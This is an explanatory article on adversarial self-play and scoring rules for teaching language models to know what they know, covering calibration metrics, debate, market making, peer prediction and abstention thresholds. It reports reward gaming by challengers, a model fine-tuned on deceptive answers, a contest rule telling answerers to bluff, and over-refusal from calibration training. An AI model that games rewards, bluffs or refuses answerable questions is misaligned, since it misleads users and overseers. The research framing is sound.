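# Adversarial self-play as a way for a language model to test its own knowledge before deployment

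## What it means for a model to know what it knows

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It gets many questions right and many wrong, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Users have little to judge an answer by except how sure the model sounds, which is often a poor guide.

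Adversarial self-play is one proposed remedy. Before release, the model, or a second model trained against it, writes many questions and searches for those the model gets wrong while sounding sure. The developer then trains the model on the results. If this works, the released model answers the questions it has the knowledge to answer and says "I don't know" to the rest.

Self-knowledge is a model's ability to tell whether it can answer a given question or do a given task correctly. The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model can answer correctly from those it cannot. Most of the research concerns closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what training has stored in its weights, without search or documents. *KnowRL* (2025), a training method based on self-knowledge, defines the term in much the same way and treats it as a separate problem from estimating uncertainty.

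### What self-knowledge is not

A model's self-knowledge is different from its accuracy. A model that answers 30 percent of questions correctly and can identify which 30 percent has complete self-knowledge, while one that answers 90 percent correctly but sounds equally sure of every answer has none. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that if two models are each right nine times in ten, the more useful one is the one that signals when its answer may be wrong.

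Calibration is close to a model knowing what it knows, but it is not the same thing. A model is calibrated on a set of questions when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A model that states 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the questions it answers correctly from the ones it gets wrong.

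Recognising questions that nobody can answer is a different skill from recognising gaps in one's own knowledge. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark for honesty, contains more than 7,600 such questions. Some ask about things that do not exist, such as the habitat of an invented animal called the Waruxim, and others ask about matters on which people have no agreed answer, such as whether alien life exists. A model might learn to decline these questions because they look odd, without knowing what it has itself learned. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model can be much better at the first skill than the second. When instructed to reply "I don't know" whenever it did not know the answer, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, declined about 92 percent of questions about invented entities. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia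 questions with answers, it declined only about 54 percent of the questions that it could not answer reliably.

Nor does self-knowledge here mean knowing facts about oneself as a system. A model may correctly give its name, its developer and its architecture, because its training data or its instructions mention them, and still be unable to tell whether it can name the capital of a particular province. (Predicting one's own behaviour, which other experiments test, is a wider skill.)

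Abstention, finally, means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A model that knows what it knows should decline the questions it would get wrong, so abstention is evidence of self-knowledge only when the refusals fall on those questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) checks this with two passes. The model is allowed to decline questions in the first pass and is told to answer those same questions in the second, which shows how many of them it would have got right.

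### Scoring confidence

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, get the same five right, and state their confidence in each answer. The squared error in the table is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Correct? | Model A: confidence | Model A: squared error | Model B: confidence | Model B: squared error |
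|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 6 | yes | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 7 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 8 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 9 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 10 | no | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
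| Mean | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors, and lower is better. Model A scores 0.16. Model B scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating an uninformative 50 percent for everything.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy group by group. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

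ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

Model A gave five answers at 0.8 confidence and got four right, and it gave five at 0.2 and got one right. Its confidence matched its accuracy in both bins, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Model B was right on 80 percent of its answers at 0.9 confidence, a gap of 0.1, and on 20 percent of its answers at 0.7, a gap of 0.5. Each bin holds half of Model B's answers, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30.

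AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The five right and five wrong answers here make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 1, which gives (16 + 4) ÷ 25 = 0.80. Both models get this score because Model B's inflated confidences don't change the order of the answers. A developer who looked only at AUROC would call the models equally good, even though Model B assigns 70 percent confidence to answers that are right one time in five.

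ECE, by contrast, does not measure whether a model gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that stated 0.5 for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score is sensitive to both faults. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the model states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

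Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, ask it to state a percentage, or infer its confidence from hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these methods can give different results for the same model, and that users see only the words.

### The 2022 starting point

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were mostly base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

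To get their first measure, P(True), the researchers sampled an answer from a model, showed the model the question with that answer, and asked whether the answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model put on "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50 percent and was poorly calibrated. Twenty worked examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped. Answers that the largest model rated above 50 percent were correct far more often than its answers in general.

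The second measure, P(IK), for "I know", is based on the question alone, without a proposed answer. The team asked the model each TriviaQA question 30 times. If 20 replies were correct, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels from the question. They tested this trivia-trained version on arithmetic, writing Python functions, LAMBADA (supplying the missing last word of a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words). They also trained a second version on all of these except GSM8K.

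| Task | AUROC: trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC: trained on all but GSM8K | Brier: trained on TriviaQA only | Brier: trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is a real case of Model B's problem, except that the predicted probabilities were mostly too low instead of too high. A predictor trained only on trivia ranked the arithmetic questions very well (0.928), but adding arithmetic to its training set still cut its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave uniformly low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent. Training a model to predict what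 it knows in one field helps only partly in others, and the ranking carries over better than the probabilities.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave itself an 18 percent chance of answering correctly. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the figure was 78 percent, although no training example had included such an article.

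These models are old, and the systems people use today have had much more training after the base stage. Kadavath and colleagues already noticed that models trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, though applying the same flattening to all their output probabilities largely fixed this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their instruction-trained versions on some 22,000 factual questions. ECE rose from 0.017–0.097 in the base models to 0.262–0.400 in the trained versions, and the number of wrong answers with at least 95 percent confidence rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of that came from the chat format, since the increase was 4- to 14-fold when three of the trained models were given the same bare prompts as the base models. The paper measured confidence as an average of word probabilities, which users never see, but *Large Language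 Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models are also worse calibrated than base models when asked to state their confidence.

Model size seems to matter less for calibration than it did in 2022. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, but that reasoning step by step before a mathematical answer could worsen their calibration. *MIRROR* (2026) found that 16 models from 8 laboratories had some knowledge of their relative strengths but were systematically overconfident, and that larger models were overconfident too. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised training on examples restored good calibration to a small model whose calibration reinforcement learning had degraded.

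A good score may not reflect self-knowledge at all. Hard questions are hard for most models, so a predictor could do well by judging difficulty and ignoring the model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using only the questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. The first model gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 on the questions it alone got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. The second gave 0.477 and 0.409. The predictions therefore contained some information specific to each model, but the gap was small, at about 0.06.

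Later results mostly point the same way. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama3-70B did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, on full test sets, a model's internal states predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's did. The clearest demonstration is in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026), which studied checkpoints, or copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. It assigned an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to later checkpoints. Over all TriviaQA questions, that confidence predicted the later checkpoints' correctness with an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.85. On the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong, the AUROC was 0.5, which is chance. Confidence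 drawn from the current checkpoint did better on those questions, even after a correction for later checkpoints' tendency to be right, so it carries some genuine signal. One possible source is an internal mechanism for recognising familiar names. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found such a mechanism, separate from those that retrieve facts about the name.

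### Why people cannot write the labels

Goldberg (2023) explains why a model can't reliably be taught to abstain with examples written by people, some with answers and some with "I don't know". Training on a question and its correct answer strengthens a good habit if the model already has the fact, but teaches it to make things up if it doesn't. The writer can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of what the model has learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of the spin-off film about Han Solo in a talk reported by The Decoder. The film is called "Solo", but a model that was never trained on the title learns from this question and answer to respond without knowing.

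The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates people who know more than it does, and underconfident when it imitates people who know less.

The label therefore has to come from the model being trained. *R-Tuning* (2023) asks the model every question and compares its replies with the answer key. Cheng and colleagues asked each question ten times, counted it as known only if all ten replies were correct, and otherwise trained the model to give a fixed refusal. After training on its own labels, Llama-2-7b-chat either answered correctly or rightly declined on 74.75 percent of the TriviaQA test questions, compared with 66.93 percent with an instruction alone. Training on labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered the figure to 69.00 percent, and labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat lowered it to 61.92 percent, below the result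 with the instruction alone. Some of this loss comes from the proportion of refusals rather than from mistakes about particular facts, because both of the other models' label sets contained many "I don't know" labels, and with Baichuan's the trained model declined almost nine questions in ten.

Labels also become outdated as the model trains. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, briefly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with certainty, then retested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69 percent of the questions where that probability had been below 50 percent. Such a rise doesn't always make the model's answer correct, but when it does, an old "I don't know" label trains the model to decline a question it can now answer. Zhu and colleagues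 count this among the causes of over-refusal, which can have a large effect. Cheng and colleagues' model reliably knew 45 percent of the test questions before training on refusals, and correctly answered under 29 percent afterwards.

### Turning the labelling into a game

Self-play can keep producing labels as the model changes. Copies of one model take different roles in a game and learn from its outcome, much as board-game programs have improved by playing against themselves. The challenger (also called the proposer, asker or generator) writes the questions, and the answerer (also called the solver or reasoner) answers them and may state a confidence. In some designs, the challenger is a separate model. The answer key may be a document, a program that checks the result, a human label, or a stand-in such as a majority vote over the model's own answers.

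In one round, the challenger might generate a question about the year a minor treaty took effect. The answerer gives a year with 90 percent confidence, but the answer key lists a different year. The answerer's squared error is 0.81, and training lowers its confidence on similar questions. The challenger receives a reward for finding the error, and training makes it more likely to generate similar questions. If the answerer had given the same wrong year with 10 percent confidence, its squared error would have been 0.01 and the challenger would have received little reward. The contest is adversarial because the challenger is rewarded for the gap between the answerer's confidence and its accuracy.

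Adversarial self-play could help with the trouble with labels. Each round tests the current model, so the labels can be updated as the model changes. The questions can also concentrate on areas where the model's confidence is misplaced, whereas a fixed test set covers only what its writers thought of. Self-play also needs few people, which matters because, as Schulman remarked in the same talk, human labellers were finding it hard to keep up with the models.

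Running the game before release exposes confident errors during training, where nobody acts on them. There is also a case for running it late in training, because self-knowledge taught early can become outdated as the model changes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a confidence estimator trained on the first 30 percent of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's pretraining reached an AUROC of 0.688 on the TriviaQA questions where later checkpoints disagreed, against 0.827 for one trained on those later checkpoints. The training between those two points was far longer than the final adjustments before a release, so the loss from those adjustments may be smaller.

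How much of the work people can hand over depends on the answer key. In 2023, Goldberg described an arrangement in which a language model compares the answer from the model being trained with a reference answer that a person has written, a task that models already performed fairly reliably. People then don't have to mark the answers, but someone must still supply the reference answers.

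## The proposed games and what their rules reward

The proposed games differ most in who or what supplies the reference answers. Several come from research on supervising models whose work people can't easily check, so their designers weren't mainly trying to teach a model where its knowledge ends. Their rules still matter for that aim because they determine whether a player gains more by bluffing or by admitting ignorance.

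### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two copies of a model, with a person as judge. Both players see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the opening answers, since a model trained against a strong opponent should open with an answer it can defend against objections.

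Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of these points, only to assess the last one. Similarly, a novice can't tell whether a professional's move in the board game Go is good, but can see who won when two strong players finish the game. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as open to testing.

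"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposed game with an analogy from the theory of computation. If the judge is an efficient algorithm and a single player submits evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE when two players argue perfectly. PSPACE includes perfect play in many board games, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

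Their one experiment involved no language. A search program played both sides, one arguing for the true identity of a handwritten digit and the other for a false one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the players revealed. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. In those debates, the player arguing for a false digit had to commit to one at the start. Without that rule, the classifier was right 74.4 percent of the time.

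Under an explicit rule of debate, the judge should reward a player that admits it doesn't know and successfully argues that nobody could be expected to settle the question within the debate. Without the second condition, a player could win every time by saying "I don't know." Players can also attach a confidence level to each piece of uncertain evidence, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the player overstated its confidence. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people would notice if players pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice an unjustified plea that the opponent failed to expose.

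Debate is hard to apply to closed-book facts because the argument has to end in something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues remark that two players can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The same problem arises with the year a minor treaty took effect. Two copies of a model that share a false belief about the date have no disagreement to debate. If they do disagree, the judge has only their assertions to go on, unless the rules let them quote a document.

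### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) keeps the human judge but gives the two models different roles. A predictor estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to a question after hearing the relevant arguments. An adversary writes an argument to move this estimate as far as possible. The predictor revises its estimate, the adversary adds another argument, and they continue until the estimate settles. Training rewards the predictor for being close to the final view at every step and the adversary for the size of each shift. The developer then releases the predictor and discards the adversary.

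Suppose the predictor starts with an estimate of 0.7 and an argument lowers it to 0.4. The adversary earns a reward for the 0.3 shift, and the predictor learns to start lower on such questions because similar arguments are likely to come up. A settled estimate resembles a market price that no trader has the information to move. This works only if the adversary maximizes its reward at each step separately. If it maximized its total reward over many steps, it would earn more by releasing its information in small pieces.

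Market making trains the released model to give a probability, which a test of self-knowledge needs. But the model is forecasting a person's opinion, so if most people hold a false belief and no argument shifts them, its best forecast is a confident prediction of the false answer. A related objection, in a reply beneath the post, is that the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas a debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better. If the task is to add up N numbers and each argument may cover only two of them, the transcript must grow in proportion to N in market making, but only with the logarithm of N in debate.

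### A model that judges itself

Ryan Greenblatt (2021), in *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, considered training a model to be truthful without human labels. The model answers a set of questions, a second copy judges whether each answer is truthful, and training makes the first copy produce more answers that the second accepts. Greenblatt called the scheme extremely naive and expected little gain. He thought the answers would probably change in style to look more truthful to the judge, and he was unsure whether any real improvement would extend beyond the training questions. A commenter had heard of similar experiments that helped, many of them unpublished.

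He also listed extensions, including giving the judge relevant passages from a source such as Wikipedia. Another extension adds a model that writes the questions and is trained to elicit inconsistencies from the other parts, an early sketch of the game between challenger and answerer.

A judge of this kind has some value. Kadavath and colleagues found that a large model's ratings of its own answers carry a signal about whether those answers are correct, so the judge's feedback could include uncertainty that the first reply left out. But the judge can't detect a false belief that both copies hold. Any reward based on agreement between a model and itself has this limitation, and these confident shared errors are the most important ones to find when looking for the boundary of the model's knowledge.

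### Peer prediction

Economists have a method for rewarding honest reports when nobody can verify them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. The method scores an answer by how much it helps a third party guess what somebody else answered. One model is the source, another is the target, and a third, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns

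log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns log(0.5 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.92 in natural logarithms. If the source's answer is misleading and the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the source loses about 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target without knowing which role they have. The expert can earn its own score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target's actual answer. This score is highest on average when the expert's estimates are honest.

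The idea is that someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't predict the right solution. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that if all the players start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any player a higher reward. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Identical starting beliefs are unrealistic, so Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for large pools of players whose beliefs vary within limits.

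In the main training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was first fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers and then trained to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The second stage recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

The method can fail when many participants are dishonest. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once half or more of the participants were deceptive, although the method worked better with a much smaller expert. Its success also depends heavily on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, the field closest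 to closed-book trivia, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

In theory, a player in peer prediction does best by reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Models that learned from similar text share misconceptions, and a shared misconception helps a model predict what the others will answer. Peer prediction is therefore better suited to a model that hides what it knows than to one that doesn't know.

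### A game with stated confidence

None of these proposals compares a model's confidence in its own answer with the truth. The game between challenger and answerer does.

Suppose the answerer samples ten answers to one question, states a confidence of 0.9 each time, and is right four times. The squared error is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so the mean Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.49. The formula given earlier, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), splits this score into two terms. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, the first term is 0.25, which is the penalty for miscalibration. The second term is 0.24, which the answerer would still score if it stated 0.4 and could lower only by changing its answers.

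The challenger could earn the whole score or only the excess over the unavoidable part. The table compares the two payoffs on four questions.

| Answerer's state | Stated confidence | Share correct | Whole score | Unavoidable part | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly overconfident | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.490 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Honest about a coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.023 |
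| Underconfident | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Both payoffs are highest for the badly overconfident case at first, but they diverge once training has corrected it. A challenger that earns the whole score then scores higher on the coin flip than on either of the remaining cases of real miscalibration. When the answerer has become calibrated everywhere, the whole score is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5, so the challenger does best by writing questions that the answerer gets right half the time, such as "I have tossed a coin; which side is up?" Multiple-choice questions that nobody can answer also earn points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence, uses 0.1875 as the baseline score for a model that guesses among four options and honestly reports 25 percent. A challenger that earns only the excess gets nothing from any of these questions.

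*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a version of self-play in which the challenger's reward for a query is the negative of the answerer's average reward on it. This version aims to improve responses rather than calibration, but the same incentive applies, because a hopeless query earns the challenger as much reward as an instructive one. The method also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which stops the challenger from producing meaningless strings that no answerer could handle.

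Rewarding the excess requires estimating the true rate q. If the answerer is right half the time on a question and states 0.5, ten samples will usually not contain exactly five right answers, so the estimated excess will average 0.025 instead of zero. A challenger that writes thousands of questions and keeps the highest-scoring ones will collect many that scored well by chance. Subtracting the expected sampling error corrects the average, but the developer should still draw fresh samples before counting a question as a discovery.

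The answerer's payoff also needs to reward correct answers. Otherwise, the answerer can earn a nearly perfect Brier score by giving useless answers at zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a model trained on that score alone abstained on more than 90% of questions.

### The selection problem

Now suppose the answerer states 0.9 on 1,000 different questions and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that set. A challenger that has the correct answers can present only the 100 questions the answerer got wrong, and the excess on each is 0.81. The challenger selected these questions using information the answerer may not have had. The result doesn't show a fault in the 0.9, which was correct for the 1,000 questions as a group.

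Training on the 100 can do harm. If the answerer can't tell them from the other 900, its best reply to this challenger is to state zero confidence on everything, and its Brier score over all 1,000 questions would worsen from 0.09 to 0.90. But if something does set the 100 apart, such as an unusual subject or a trace of uncertainty inside the model, the same training could lower confidence only on those questions, which would improve the model's self-knowledge. The challenger earns the same amount in both cases, so you can't tell from its payoff which has happened.

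Calibration is therefore always relative to a set of questions. Rewarding only the excess error doesn't solve this, because the amount of unavoidable error also depends on the set. A model that always gives the same answer to a question is either always right or always wrong on it. If each question is judged separately, the model has no unavoidable error, and every wrong answer stated at 0.9 confidence counts as miscalibration, even though over the 1,000 questions those wrong answers are the one in ten that 0.9 confidence allows for.

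The answerer can also select questions by refusing the hardest ones, which makes it look better calibrated on the rest. *ConfidenceBench* therefore counts a refusal as a random choice made with 25 percent confidence.

### Limiting the challenger to describable groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) addresses the selection problem in research on fairness. A bank's model predicts how likely each applicant is to repay a loan. After the loans come due, an auditor picks out a group who repaid more often than the model predicted. The model may have missed something about them, or they may just have been lucky. The paper proposes holding the model responsible only for groups that somebody could have identified efficiently from the data the model had.

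They call the resulting standard multicalibration. Take a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated to within α if, in every group in the collection and at every predicted value v, the average true probability among the members who received that value is within α of v:

|v − average true probability of members of S with prediction v| ≤ α, for every group S and value v

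The full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group, since some predicted values will have too few members to check.

In the question game, the challenger would have to describe a group by features of the questions themselves, and questions would then be drawn at random from that group. Suppose the answerer got 130 of 200 questions on minor treaties right, or 65 percent, and 770 of the other 800, or about 96 percent. The challenger can name minor treaties as a group and earn a payoff for the gap between 90 and 65 percent. If the answerer now states 0.65 on treaties and 0.96 elsewhere, its Brier score over all 1,000 questions falls from 0.09 to about 0.074. "Questions this model gets wrong" doesn't qualify as a group, because nobody can tell from a question's text whether it belongs.

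Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that such predictors exist and needn't be much more complicated than the descriptions of the groups. If a circuit of size s can check membership in any of the groups, and each group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, then a circuit of size on the order of s ÷ (α⁴γ) is enough to make the predictions. They also show how to correct an existing predictor until it meets the standard, without making it less accurate.

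The algorithm needs examples with known outcomes (in this setting, an answer key) and a way to find the groups where the predictions are off. Searching a rich collection for such a group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when no available rule fits the data exactly. For many collections, nobody knows a fast method. A language model acting as challenger might be good at proposing plausible groups, but its failure to find a fault wouldn't prove that there is none. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups below the chosen size, so a model could meet the standard and still be overconfident about a very narrow subject.

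### Calibration against an opponent

Another approach leaves the challenger unrestricted and strengthens the answerer. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) studied a game between a forecaster and an opponent called Nature, which chooses the sequence of events. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature wins by choosing a dry day whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50 percent or more and a rainy day whenever it is lower, which makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster can choose its forecasts partly at random, it can bring the stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies over a long enough sequence, whatever Nature does.

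The result depends on what the opponent sees. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one that sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) considers leaky forecasts, which the opponent knows before it acts. The forecaster then cannot guarantee ordinary calibration, but it can still guarantee a weaker form that groups nearby forecasts together. A challenger has the same advantage as this opponent if it reads the answerer's confidence before deciding which questions to submit.

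Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only the challenger's questions, not those users ask. If the challenger submitted only wrong answers, Foster and Vohra's forecaster would soon assign them probabilities near zero. It would then be calibrated on that sequence but badly underconfident on ordinary questions.

The guarantee also does not require the forecaster to know anything about the subject. Game theorist Sergiu Hart concludes that calibration is a poor test of expertise, because a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small. He recommends the Brier score instead, because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.

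### When answering pays

Users often need a model to decide whether to answer or decline more than they need its confidence as a percentage. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so declining never scores better than guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

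They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering is better than declining when this expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold t.

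| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if q = 0.40 | Expected score if q = 0.80 | Expected score if q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −5.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

A model that follows the rule at every threshold is called behaviourally calibrated. A tester can check for this by changing the threshold and seeing whether the model's answers and errors change to match, without asking the model for a probability.

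The abstention rule also removes the reward for coin-flip questions. If the challenger earns whatever the answerer loses, and the threshold is 0.5 or higher, the answerer can decline the question and the challenger gets nothing. *LivingArena* (2026), a contest in which models probe one another for gaps in their knowledge, has nearly the opposite rule. The answerer gets a point for each correct answer and the questioner gets a point for each incorrect one, with refusals counted as incorrect. The answerer's instructions are to hide its uncertainty and sound decisive when guessing. That may make the contest harder for the questioner, but as a training rule it would reward bluffing.

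The threshold rule is related to the Brier score. Suppose the developer multiplies all the points by (1 − t), so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and draws the threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A model that answers whenever its confidence p is above the threshold then earns p − p²/2 on average if its answer is right, and −p²/2 if it is wrong. Both equal half of (outcome − squared error), where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Averaged over thresholds, the rule therefore rewards both accuracy and honest confidence, and deliberately wrong answers at zero confidence earn nothing.

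With a single threshold t of 0.75, the rule gives the model no reason to distinguish an 80 percent chance of being correct from a 99 percent one. A model that declines every question scores zero, which is the best available result against a challenger that asks only what the model doesn't know, so the game has to include enough questions that the model can answer. Most importantly, the rule rewards the model for acting on a good estimate of q, but the model still has to learn to make one.

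### Who holds the answer key

Every payoff in the confidence game depends on someone being able to mark the answers. Errors in the answer key do more damage in an adversarial game than in an ordinary test because the challenger has a reason to look for them. Suppose an answerer gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, but the key is wrong on 30 of those 950. The marking shows 80 errors, 30 of them caused by the key. If training cuts the answerer's real errors from 50 to 10, the key accounts for 30 of the remaining 40. As the answerer improves, more of its apparent confident errors are mistakes in the key, and training on them teaches it to doubt things it knows.

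These rules work worst when the challenger also writes the answer key. In a question game in *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025), the questioner supplies both the question and its "correct answer". It takes a point from the respondent if the respondent answers wrong and gives one up if the respondent answers right. Unless something else checks the supplied answer, the questioner can enter a false one and take a point from a respondent that knows the truth. Scoring can also fail with an honest questioner if it is a copy of the respondent, because both may make the same mistake, which the game will then mark as correct.

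Letting a program decide avoids this. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), models take turns over 50 rounds setting one another tasks with verifiable answers. Each new question must differ from the player's earlier ones by a minimum distance, so that a player can't score repeatedly from a single weakness. The same rule would help in a search for the boundary of a model's knowledge, by stopping a challenger from returning to a gap it has already found.

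*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes Adversarial Taboo, a game in which one copy of a model tries to make another say a secret word without noticing, while the second copy tries to work out the word and announce it. The rules alone determine the winner, so a search of the transcript for the word is enough to check who won. The models' scores on reasoning tests improved, but neither player states how confident it is or risks anything on a fact about the world, so the game gives no training in self-knowledge.

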